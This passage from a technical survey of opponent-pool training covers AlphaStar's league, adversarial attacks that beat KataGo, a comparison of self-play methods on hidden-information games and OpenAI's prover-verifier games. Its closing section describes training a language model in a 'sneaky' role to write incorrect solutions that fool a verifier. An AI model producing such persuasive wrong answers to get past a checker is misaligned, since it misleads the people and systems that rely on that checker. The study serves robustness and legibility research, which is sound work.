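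AlphaStar got its variety from 971,000 recorded human games. Each policy began by learning to imitate them. Reinforcement learning then penalized the policy when its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation policy. Main agents also received a target drawn from a human game, such as the first 20 units and buildings to construct, and sometimes a reward for following it. They therefore had to keep training on many different openings, including some they would have dropped if rewarded only for winning.

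| Use of human games | Elo rating |
| --- | --- |
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| With the penalty for moving away from it | 1,400 |
| With targets from human games as well | 1,540 |

Without human games, the policy was weaker than the game's very easy built-in bot, which has a rating of 418. Training from the imitation policy without the penalty or the targets added only 84 points to the rating of imitation alone. Using both added another 520, while the two types of exploiter added 284 in the league runs. The exploiters also depended on human games, because every reset returned them to the imitation policy, which could already play competently.

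### What the league cost

Each of the 12 policies trained on 32 of Google's third-generation TPUs, chips designed for neural networks, and played 16,000 games at a time. The league used 384 TPUs and about 50,000 processor cores for 44 days and created almost 900 stored policies. Nine of the 12 policies were exploiters, so three quarters of the hardware trained policies that DeepMind never meant to deploy.

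Storing the league's policies took relatively few resources. Each network uses 55 million of its weights to play, so storing those weights for 900 policies takes about 200 gigabytes at four bytes per weight. Analysing the league was more demanding and used around 130 million games, or roughly 320 per pair of stored policies.

### A smaller copy that got stuck

The closest independent replication, Tencent's *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), rebuilt AlphaStar's league for Zerg players on one map, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. Its hardware processed training data at a thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed.

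The copy improved with training but lost its variety. In several runs, the main agent settled within a few days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used only a few types of unit. Resetting the exploiters was part of the problem. Giving them as many training steps between resets as AlphaStar's exploiters had would have taken more than ten days each time. With fewer steps, they could hardly catch up with the main agent, and the gap widened as it improved.

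Han and colleagues responded with new kinds of exploiter. Some start from policies that imitate human games featuring one particular unit or strategy, such as an early attack with workers. Others sometimes continue from an earlier exploiter that wins between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent, instead of starting over. In one-week tests on the same hardware, the new exploiters used a wider range of units than those in the copied league, and the main agents they trained against became stronger.

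The full system also included a few hand-written rules and, later, a penalty for moving too far from the policy's previous saved copy. After 57 days on 144 graphics processors, it had stored 583 policies. The main agent won more than half its games against all of them except a few of the newest exploiters. It won all 24 games against two players ranked Master, the league below Grandmaster, and 11 of 12 against two Grandmasters.

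This supports league training in general, but it only partly replicates AlphaStar, because the faithful copy failed and the version that worked had several additions. The failure doesn't prove that the original design needs AlphaStar's computing power, because Han and colleagues also used a much smaller network, a weaker imitation policy and only one race. Even the full-scale league may have had some trouble with variety. Han and colleagues examined AlphaStar's games against humans and found that its Zerg agent used the same four types of unit in every Zerg-against-Zerg match.

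They also mention a Terran program that used similar methods and won some exhibition games against professionals, but say that many details of its design and testing are unclear. The results of AlphaStar's ablations still come from DeepMind's runs. Vinyals and colleagues describe the agents for the three races as independent experiments, but all three trained against one another in the same league.

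### Making exploiters cheaper

Later work has tried to make each exploiter more effective. Huang (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, gave exploiters specific goals and trained the league's policies to model their opponents during a game. The paper reports training a stronger program than AlphaStar with orders of magnitude less computing power.

Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax Exploiter*, make use of the fact that an exploiter's target is a frozen network. In their system, that network estimates how well it can expect to do from any position. The exploiter normally gets a reward only at the end of a game, so it can take a long time to learn which moves helped. They add a smaller reward at every move:

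reward = game reward − α × γ × (target's estimate of its best option in the next position)

Here γ is slightly less than 1 and discounts later rewards, and α sets the weight given to the target's estimate of its own position. A move that lowers this estimate therefore earns more reward immediately. The extra term disappears when the game ends.

The target's estimates can be wrong, especially against strategies it has never faced, which are the ones an exploiter looks for. Bairamian and colleagues therefore keep α small. In Connect 4, where the target's estimates came from a search of only three moves, a learner that relied entirely on them lost most of its games. A learner that gave them a weight of 0.01 learned much faster than one that didn't use them.

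They also tested the method in For Honor, a commercial sword-fighting game, with a small league of one main agent and one main exploiter. The league used two GPUs and no human data. An exploiter counted as finished when it won 85% of its duels against the frozen main agent. In 100 hours, the league with the new reward produced 16 finished exploiters, while the ordinary league produced 13. The main agent from the league with the new reward won 80% of 1,000 duels against the main agent from the ordinary league.

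Producing more exploiters did not always improve the main agent. Another version of the league penalized exploiters for getting hit. Its best run produced more finished exploiters in 24 hours than the ordinary league's best run, but its main agent lost 67% of duels against the ordinary league's main agent. These comparisons use only the best of several runs for each method, and they don't measure exploitability because the main agents were tested only against one another.

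Smaller leagues have also been tested on football games. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) used a main agent, prioritised opponents and exploiters. *Fictitious Cross-Play* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) trained one main policy against itself, its past versions and a set of counter-policies. The counter-policies trained against the main policy's past versions. The main policy won over 94% of full 11-a-side matches against the programs available for comparison, including the hardest built-in opponent.

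Xu and colleagues used frozen opponents for a reason specific to team games. Under plain self-play, a team can settle on a plan that no player can improve alone, even though the players could improve it by changing together. Frozen opponents make that joint change easier to find because the other side isn't adapting.

Running many learners in parallel can be inefficient. *Efficient Parallel Design for Self-Play in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2025) examines Pipeline PSRO, which trains several policies in levels. When a higher policy plays a lower one that is still learning, the method uses only the higher policy's record of the game and discards the lower policy's. Splitting the hardware equally also leaves less for each learner, and in the paper's experiments Pipeline PSRO improved more slowly at first than ordinary PSRO.

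The study's method lets both policies learn from the game, starts each new policy from a weighted average of existing networks, and makes newer policies explore more. The study tested it in MiniStar, a simplified version of StarCraft II in which two groups of five units fight without bases or resources. After 20 million steps, the method had the highest expected win rate with all three races, ahead of plain self-play and three kinds of PSRO. It also had the lowest exploitability on a table of results between 888 AlphaStar policies, though that test involves no network training. The comparison didn't include a league with exploiters, so how much training such a league would save is still unknown.

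## Go programs trained against a growing list of adversaries

AlphaStar's exploiters made its main agents stronger, but nobody measured how well they would do against a new exploiter from outside the league. Researchers have run that kind of test in Go by retraining a superhuman program against one adversary after another, then training new adversaries to attack it.

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time of these experiments, learned mainly by self-play. Before each move it searches possible continuations, and it plays better with a larger search. The size of a search is its number of visits, and with 4,096 visits per move KataGo is much stronger than any human.

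### Beating KataGo without being good at Go

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained networks to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. Each adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversaries started from random weights, so they trained against early versions of KataGo first and stronger ones later.

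The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's compute. It got KataGo to pass too early, then ended the game while ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this strategy with a hand-written rule and trained a second adversary.

The second adversary found a weakness in how KataGo evaluates rings of stones. It gets KataGo to surround a small group of the adversary's stones with a ring of its own, then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at 99% for most of the game, and often detects the threat only one move before the capture. This cyclic attack (named after the ring, not after cycling in training) won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search and 97% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, it still won 72% of 50 games.

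Wang and colleagues estimated that training the adversary took 14% as much compute as training KataGo, although a later estimate of KataGo's compute lowers that to 10%. Amateur players beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* argues that such cycles become rarer as skill increases, but this one includes both a very weak player and a superhuman one.

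### Adding positions from known attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions taken from the cyclic attack. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 test games against KataGo at 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it started winning again using a slightly different version of the same attack.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) repeated this test on later versions of KataGo. The table gives the extra training for each adversary in GPU-days. One GPU-day is a single V100 graphics processor running for one day.

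| KataGo version | Training on attack positions | Extra training for the new adversary | Its win rate at 4,096 visits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 1,155 GPU-days | 47% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 1,098 GPU-days | 65% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 293 GPU-days | 75% |

The adversaries trained in different ways, so their rising win rates don't mean that KataGo was getting easier to beat. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the adversary for December 2023 learned slowly because it had happened to find a narrow form of the attack. Still, more than a year of training on attack positions did not stop a new cyclic attack from winning most of its games.

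They also found a different kind of attack, in which the adversary gets KataGo to give up two stones that it can't immediately recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This adversary won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. KataGo's developer then added positions from both of that year's adversaries to the training data. By May 2024, the new attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. KataGo could learn to stop known attacks, but new adversaries found others.

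### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues then ran a more systematic version of this contest, called iterated adversarial training. They started with the 2022 version of KataGo and the cyclic adversary from Wang and colleagues. In each round, the program trained until its results against the latest adversary stopped improving. It played 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary Go skill. The adversary then trained against the improved program, starting from its own weights from the previous round.

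The program played only the newest adversary, but its training data still included the games from every earlier round. Tseng and colleagues did not plan this but think it probably helped the program keep its defences against earlier adversaries. Keeping old games differs from checkpoint replay because the games show how earlier versions of the program handled those adversaries, not how the current version would.

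| Round | Training the program (GPU-days) | Training the adversary (GPU-days) | Largest search the adversary trained against (visits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| **Total** | **282** | **5,114** | |

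The attacks took 18 times as much compute as the defences. The compute used per attack doesn't rise steadily from round to round, but the rounds had different stopping points, so the figures don't show whether the program was getting harder to attack. The attack compute also includes 420 GPU-days in round 4 for an early stage of training that Tseng and colleagues later thought they could have skipped.

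Each version of the program learned to beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones, provided it could search at least a little. At 256 visits, it quickly reached a win rate above 95% against the latest adversary, but rarely 100%. The final program won about 97% of its training games against the eighth adversary. It was slightly weaker than the original KataGo at ordinary Go, losing 66% of their games at 4,096 visits, but still superhuman.

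Tseng and colleagues attacked the final program with three new adversaries. One was the ninth in the series. The other two had never played against the program's intermediate versions, so they give a better idea of what an outside attacker could do.

| New adversary | Starting point | Compute, as a share of the final program's | Win rate against the final program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ninth in the series | The eighth adversary | 26% | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
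| First outsider | An early version of the original adversary, from before it found the cyclic attack | 5% | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Second outsider | The original adversary | 9% | 91% at 512 visits, 5% at 4,096 |

The shares include the compute used to train whatever each adversary started from. All three adversaries used cyclic attacks. The training gave some protection. Both outsiders nearly always lost at 4,096 visits, whereas the original adversary had won 97% of its games against the original KataGo at that setting. But the ninth adversary won often even at 65,536 visits, although it had never trained against more than 512 visits.

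### Why beating the pool is not enough

Neither cycling nor forgetting explains these losses. Later versions of the program beat earlier adversaries, and later adversaries generally beat earlier versions of the program. This run would look like steady progress under the usual test, which plays each side against the other's earlier versions.

That test covers only existing opponents, but exploitability depends on the best possible opponent. The worst result against a pool is therefore only a lower bound on exploitability, which can be much higher. If a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and each player plays each colour half the time, an adversary that wins 3% of its games averages −0.94. One that wins 91% averages 0.82, so the exploitability is at least 0.82.

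A failed attack does not show that a program is robust. The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did poorly against the versions of the program they had trained to beat, but the ninth beat all the earlier versions, including those three, even when they searched heavily. A developer who stopped after round eight might have wrongly concluded that the program had become robust. Tseng and colleagues think the three failed adversaries probably got stuck during training. The original cyclic adversary also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked, so it is hard to know when an adversary has trained for long enough.

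Ordinary matches can hide differences in exploitability too. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) tested programs for the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Programs that performed about equally against each other differed by 28 points against a learner trained to exploit them. The study did only one exploitability run per defence, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Changing the network

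KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods of points. Its developer suggested that such networks learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program learned only from self-play and won two of three games against professionals.

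The original adversary, which had never played the transformer program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After 409 GPU-days of further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits, again with a cyclic attack, so convolution is not the only cause of the weakness. But the attack took a lot of compute relative to the 563 GPU-days used to train the transformer program. That program was also weaker than KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

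*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) got more encouraging results by alternating convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the original adversary's attack probability was 24% with the mixed network, compared with 70% with a purely convolutional network trained on the same human games. The test used a known attack, which KataGo also learned to resist by training on attack positions. It doesn't show how the mixed network would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

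KataGo has since released transformer networks. The Go analysis service AI Sensei reports in its announcement, *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, that analysis is significantly stronger, with fewer mistakes in complicated fights. No one appears to have published a test of these networks against newly trained adversaries, and the earlier results are a reason not to assume that the weakness is gone.

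### Too few adversaries or too little generalisation

The final program may have been exploitable because it had trained against too few adversaries, and they were too similar. There were only eight after the original, all from one lineage and all using cyclic attacks. Several were weak, and Tseng and colleagues doubt that the program learned much from those. Defending against each known attack also took little compute, and new defences did not undo the old ones. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program.

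It is unknown how large the list would have to be. In a comment on *Beyond the board: exploring AI robustness through Go*, KataGo's developer says that cyclic positions come in a huge number of combinations, since the ring can vary in size and in the shapes in and around it. He adds that once an adversary has found one that works, its training does little to push it toward others. More rounds could therefore keep producing new variants for a long time. If each new attack used the average compute of the nine attacks, a hundred more would take about 57,000 GPU-days, over two and a half times the compute used to train the original KataGo.

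The other possibility is that the network generalises poorly from the attacks it has seen. The best evidence for this is that the new attacks were so similar to the old ones. If the pool had only lacked the right kind of opponent, the final program should have lost to something unfamiliar, but it lost to more cyclic attacks. The variants differ in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. These differences are minor to a human player, and someone who can stop one of the attacks can almost certainly stop them all, usually by capturing the group inside the ring first. The program had trained on many games where this capture mattered and still had not learned a rule that covered the next variant.

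The two explanations are compatible, since a network that learns less from each adversary needs more of them. The Go results point more strongly to poor generalisation, but nine rounds in one line of descent don't rule out that a larger and more varied pool would work. A more direct test would train many adversaries from different starting points, add them to the pool in increasing numbers, and measure how much compute a new adversary needs after each addition. If the compute needed rose quickly, more rounds might be enough.

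Tseng and colleagues suggest finding more efficient ways to train varied adversaries, or using methods such as policy-space response oracles that might discover cyclic attacks without help. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) gives some evidence on more varied opponent pools from the fighting game Street Fighter, where policies trained with a league or with policy-space response oracles were mostly harder to exploit than one trained only in single-player mode. Human players could still beat the tested policies fairly consistently by defending and using well-timed low kicks.

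## A test of 7,000 training runs against ordinary policy gradients

The attacks on KataGo could give only a lower bound on its exploitability, but Rudolph and colleagues used games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. They compared ordinary policy gradient methods, which adjust a network in small steps to make successful actions more likely, with methods built on fictitious play, double oracle and a related technique. They hypothesized that well-tuned policy gradients in self-play would do at least as well as the other methods in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information.

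### Five games with an exact answer

Four of the games use a 3-by-3 board on which neither player sees the other's pieces. Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe is noughts and crosses played this way. In Dark Hex, one player tries to connect the top of the board to the bottom and the other tries to connect left to right. A player who picks an occupied cell must choose another, except in the "abrupt" versions, where the player loses the turn. In the fifth game, Liar's Dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice. The players then take turns raising a claim about all four dice until one challenges it.

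| Game | States | Situations a player can tell apart | First player's average result at equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liar's Dice | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.02 |
| Dark Hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.00 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.38 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.67 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.55 |

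Most earlier papers measured exact exploitability in games like Leduc Hold'em, which has 9,457 states. Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe has about two million times as many. Rudolph and colleagues argue that Leduc mainly tests precision, because a learner meets the same few situations repeatedly. In a larger game, it must also play well in situations it has never seen. Their software represents each game in a form roughly 1,000 times more compact than the full tree and usually calculates exploitability in 30 to 90 seconds.

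### Seven methods on the same budget

The test included neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), PSRO and five methods that keep less of their history or none. One of the five, ESCHER, is a neural version of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). At each decision, CFR adds up how much more each action would have scored than the policy did, and favours the actions with the largest totals. Another, R-NaD, is the method DeepMind used for Stratego. The other three are PPO, a variant of it called PPG, and magnetic mirror descent (MMD), which Samuel Sokota and others introduced in 2023.

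| Method | What it keeps from the past | Exploitability in the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NFSP | A sample of its past behaviour and a network that imitates it | Sometimes close to the policy gradients, usually worse |
| PSRO | Every policy it has trained | Mostly poor, with occasional success in Dark Hex |
| ESCHER | Past regrets and a network that imitates its average policy | Poor in every game |
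| R-NaD | An earlier policy as a reference point, not as an opponent | Sometimes close to the policy gradients, usually worse |
| MMD, PPO, PPG | No past opponents | Best overall, and roughly level with one another |

All the methods used networks of the same size and trained for 10 million steps. For each method, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings, with most settings between one-eighth and eight times the default. They ran each of the 350 combinations three times on every game. They then ran the best five combinations for each method and game another ten times with new random seeds, so that a lucky tuning run could not decide the result.

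The first version of the study covered the four board games in 5,600 runs. Adding Liar's Dice brought the total to 7,000 runs and 345,000 CPU hours, or about 49 CPU hours per run.

### What the runs showed

None of the methods based on fictitious play, double oracle or regret minimisation outperformed the policy gradients. The study plots the final exploitabilities but tabulates them only for PSRO on the four board games. In each game, half of PSRO's 50 combinations ended at about 0.99 or higher, where 1 means losing every game to the best opponent. The best tenth ended below a threshold of 0.72 to 0.80, depending on the game. In a separate check of their MMD code, Rudolph and colleagues measured exploitabilities of about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and about 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex.

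PSRO did worse when each of its policies could train for up to 20 times as many games. The threshold for the best tenth rose to between 0.88 and 0.97, probably because the budget of 10 million steps then allowed too few policies. Each of these board games lasts at least five moves, so a policy that trains for 160,000 games uses at least 800,000 steps, and the budget covers at most twelve such policies.

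Dark Hex may have suited PSRO better because the first player has a winning strategy that requires no randomness, so one good policy in the pool is enough for that player. Some PSRO runs found an equilibrium, but the same settings failed with other random seeds.

Head-to-head games gave a similar ranking. The table shows PPO's average score per game against the three methods that store a history. A win scores 1 and a loss −1. Each side moved first in half the games.

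| Game | Against NFSP | Against ESCHER | Against PSRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liar's Dice | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Dark Hex | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Liar's Dice has no draws, so PPO's score of 0.09 against NFSP means that it won about 55% of those games, and its score of 0.49 against PSRO means that it won about 75%. MMD and PPG scored within 0.04 of PPO against every opponent in the table, and the three were almost even with one another. These results are consistent with the exploitability measurements, although match results can hide differences in exploitability.

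Rudolph and colleagues also ran exact versions of some of the older algorithms, without neural networks. The table gives exploitability after 512 iterations. Discounted CFR is a faster variant of CFR that gives less weight to early regrets.

| Game | Fictitious play | CFR | Discounted CFR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dark Hex | Below 0.000001 | Below 0.000001 | Below 0.000001 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.193 | 0.030 | 0.0010 |
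| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.0004 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.287 | 0.016 | 0.0004 |

Fictitious play was slow even with perfect best responses. In the last game, at the rate Karlin conjectured, it would need about 640,000 times as many iterations as discounted CFR to do as well. CFR also relies on an average of past policies, and it did very well, so keeping a history is not a handicap in itself. It is hard, though, to adapt CFR to neural networks. ESCHER, for example, has to collect data by choosing actions at random, which makes it hard to reach the situations that matter.

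### Why the loop dies down

Policy gradients can cycle in rock-paper-scissors, so their success here needs an explanation. Rudolph and colleagues start from the rule that MMD uses to choose its next policy:

next policy = the π that maximises E[q(A)] − α × KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) × KL(π, current policy)

E[q(A)] is the expected value of the action A that π chooses. KL measures how far apart two policies are and is zero when they are identical. The second term pulls the policy towards a fixed reference policy ρ. If ρ gives every action the same probability, this term works like an entropy bonus, a reward for randomness. The third term keeps the new policy close to the current one, and a smaller η means smaller steps. PPO and PPG also have an entropy bonus and limit the size of each update, but they calculate the limit differently.

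Suppose two rock-paper-scissors players share a policy that starts very close to one third on each move, and they update it by this rule with η = 0.1. The policy circles the equilibrium, and α determines whether the circle grows or shrinks.

| α | Distance from equilibrium after 500 updates |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.3 times the starting distance |
| 0.01 | 1.4 times |
| 0.05 | 0.19 times |
| 0.1 | 0.016 times |

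Each update shifts the policy towards the move that beats its current bias, and overshoots slightly. The pull towards randomness reduces that bias. With α = 0.1, this pull outweighs the overshoot unless the step size η is above about 0.62, in which case the policy spirals outwards again.

The entropy bonus moves the policy away from the true equilibrium to a point where the bonus and the payoffs balance. With α = 0.1, a player choosing between two actions whose values differ by 0.1 still picks the worse one 27% of the time. A developer therefore needs enough randomness to stop the cycling without making the policy play badly.

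In the five games, the policy gradient methods did best on average with an entropy coefficient between 0.05 and 0.2. Seven widely used software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01 by default. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that these low defaults are one reason PPO looked weak in earlier papers. They also suggest that researchers expected PPO to fail and had little incentive to tune a baseline that might beat their own method.

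Theory now covers some regularised policy gradients, though not the exact algorithms in the test. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, prove that at least one policy produced during training comes close to the equilibrium of the regularised game, but they don't identify which one. Their method uses a special regulariser and takes smaller steps at early decisions than at later ones. *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* proves convergence for regularised methods in which the players take turns updating.

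### How fair the comparison was

Each method got 50 combinations of settings. NFSP had 13 settings to tune and PPO had eight, so those combinations covered less of NFSP's range. PPG had 15 settings and still did well, so this can't fully explain NFSP's weaker results.

The methods' default settings also came from different sources. Rudolph and colleagues set the default entropy coefficient for the policy gradients to 0.05, based on Sokota's successful experiments with MMD. NFSP's defaults came from an example for Leduc Hold'em that trains for 20 million games, whereas the test stopped after 10 million steps. In preliminary experiments, all the methods were still improving at that point, so a longer test might have changed the ranking.

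The test doesn't isolate the effect of training against past opponents, because the methods also differed in other ways. NFSP and PSRO learned their best responses with DQN and trained a separate network for each player. The winning policy gradient methods, PPO and its relatives, used one network for both. The poor results of NFSP and PSRO could partly reflect these choices. A cleaner test would train PPO with the same entropy bonus in every run and vary only the share of games played against old checkpoints.

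The study did not test that mixture, although OpenAI Five had used it in 2019. It also left out league training and dozens of newer variants of PSRO and NFSP, such as Anytime PSRO. Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that any of those variants might have done better, and they don't claim to have proved their hypothesis.

Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, comes closer to the missing comparison. In Big 2, a four-player card game, PPO with a limited training budget learned more from playing its current policy than from playing checkpoints or fixed opponents, and a moderate entropy bonus helped. But Patwa measured strength against random, greedy and rule-based players. Those tests don't show how easily a best response could beat the trained policy, or whether the policy had lost the ability to beat its own past versions.

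AlphaStar's results show why that matters, since adding past opponents to self-play greatly reduced forgetting but hardly changed the agent's rating. AlphaStar's penalty for moving away from human play resembles MMD's penalty for moving away from ρ. If the self-play run had the same penalty, as seems likely, regularisation alone did not prevent forgetting in StarCraft.

Game size may explain the difference. On a nine-cell board, an entropy bonus makes the learner play every move occasionally, so it keeps practising its replies to all of them. In StarCraft, a little randomness in each action rarely produces a complete alternative strategy.

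### Later work on the rival remedy

No independent group appears to have repeated the full comparison. The closest follow-up, *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026), shares an author with the original study. In it, exact exploitability was more than 15% lower than with tuned versions of PPO, MMD and PPG.

Fan and Farina's method reduces the noise in PPO's estimates of how good an action was. Suppose a player in matching pennies shows heads and the opponent secretly chooses at random. PPO may record the action as a success or a failure depending on the opponent's choice, although its true average value is zero. Fan and Farina train a second network to predict the value of every action, then average over the actions the players might have taken next. Their method also beat Slumbot, a strong program for no-limit Texas Hold'em, without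 searching during play. This result suggests that regularised self-play can work in much larger games, but it doesn't measure exploitability. The tuned baselines in their exploitability tests were all policy gradient methods, so those tests don't show whether training against past opponents helps.

Other researchers have started to combine the two remedies. *BluffJAX* (2026), a collection of hidden-information games for testing learning algorithms, trains PPO together with neural fictitious self-play. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) uses two forms of regularised PPO, one that pulls the policy towards uniform randomness and another that pulls it towards a moving average of its own past weights. The moving average keeps a record of the past in the space of one extra network, but the learner never plays against it.

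### What a pool of old opponents has to beat

A well-regularised PPO learner does not need an opponent pool, a table of results between stored policies or a second network to imitate their average. A developer can deploy the latest network directly at the end of training. An opponent pool is worth adding only if it improves on this baseline. An improvement over PPO with an entropy coefficient of 0 or 0.01 may only show that the PPO policy had too little randomness. The right entropy coefficient, α, also depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward is multiplied by ten, α must be too to have the same effect.

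Tuning the baseline also takes compute. At the study's average of 49 CPU hours per run, the 150 tuning runs for one method on one game would take about 7,400 CPU hours. Rudolph and colleagues could also choose the best settings by exact exploitability, which can't be computed in StarCraft or a debate between language models. A developer working on those would have to tune against trained attackers and might choose settings that only look robust. An opponent pool could still be worth using if it worked well with little tuning, but PSRO showed no sign of that in these games.

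## Verifiers trained on the solutions of earlier provers

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a large language model, the prover, to solve grade-school maths problems, and a much smaller one, the verifier, to judge whether the solutions were correct. Each verifier learned from the solutions of all the earlier provers, while each prover trained only against the current verifier.

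When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover only for correct answers, it solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when they judged these solutions. The researchers hoped that a prover that had to convince a weak verifier would also write solutions clear enough for people to check.

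### What happens in each round

Kirchner and colleagues split a set of problems with known answers into two halves, one for the verifier and one for the prover. Each round starts with a new verifier, which learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. For one solution of each kind, training increases

1 / (1 + e^−(V(correct) − V(incorrect)))

where V is the verifier's score. This is the probability that the verifier gives to the right ordering, so a gap of 2 points means 88%.

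The prover then trains against that verifier by reinforcement learning. One network plays two roles, set by its prompt. In the helpful role it should write convincing correct solutions, and in the sneaky role convincing incorrect ones. It writes a batch of solutions to each problem, and each solution's reward depends on how far it scores above the batch average. An incorrect solution that scores 2 points above average earns 2 in the sneaky role and −2 in the helpful role. Any solution that doesn't score above average gets −1.

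The new prover's solutions then go into the training data for the next verifier. OpenAI reports that this stops the same exploit from working in the next round, so the prover has to look for another. Both models return to their starting weights after each round, so only the training data carry over.

### Fictitious play with one memory

This scheme resembles fictitious play, but only on the verifier's side.

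| | Fictitious play | Prover-verifier training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First player trains against | The average of all the opponent's past play | Solutions from the base prover and all earlier provers |
| Second player trains against | The average of all the opponent's past play | The current verifier only |
| Order of moves | Both at once | Verifier, then prover |
| Quality of each response | Exact best response | Whatever a limited training run finds |
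| Result | Both players' averages | The latest verifier and prover |

Each earlier prover supplies an equal share of the verifier's training data. If the base prover supplies the same share, a verifier trained on n provers gets 1/n of its data from each, which is how fictitious play weights past rounds. But the data don't reflect how often each prover makes mistakes, because Kirchner and colleagues balance every prover's solutions to be half correct and half incorrect.

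Rock-paper-scissors shows the effect of giving only one player a memory. Suppose player 1 plays the best response to the average of player 2's past moves, and player 2 then plays the best response to player 1's latest move. If player 1 opens with rock and keeps its move when tied, it plays rock, scissors, paper, while player 2 plays paper, rock, scissors. Player 2's history is then a perfect mixture, as it is again after every third round, so it reaches balance much faster than in ordinary fictitious play. Yet player 1 loses every round, because player 2 always knows player 1's latest move.

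A verifier can avoid cycling because whether a solution is correct doesn't depend on who wrote it. Learning to catch a new kind of error doesn't require accepting an old one, so a single verifier could in principle beat every prover. It can still fail if it has too few examples or too little capacity to learn from them.

Robinson's theorem wouldn't cover this game even with exact best responses, because the helpful prover and the verifier both gain when the verifier accepts a correct solution. Kirchner and colleagues prove a different result for an idealised game where the verifier moves first, choosing the strategy that does best against the prover's best response. At equilibrium, the helpful prover always writes correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and no incorrect solution can fool the verifier. Training against a history of old provers only roughly approximates this game, since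 the history contains only the errors that provers have found so far.

### How hard the verifiers were to fool

With each round of training, the sneaky prover took more steps to find incorrect solutions that scored as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. This could have been because one network played both roles, so Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers only to be sneaky. As in Go, new attackers are a stronger test than old opponents.

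The three kinds of attacker had different rewards. The first had the reward described above. The second got the verifier's score for an incorrect solution and a fixed penalty for a correct one. The third got the verifier's score whether or not the solution was correct, and counted as successful when fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct.

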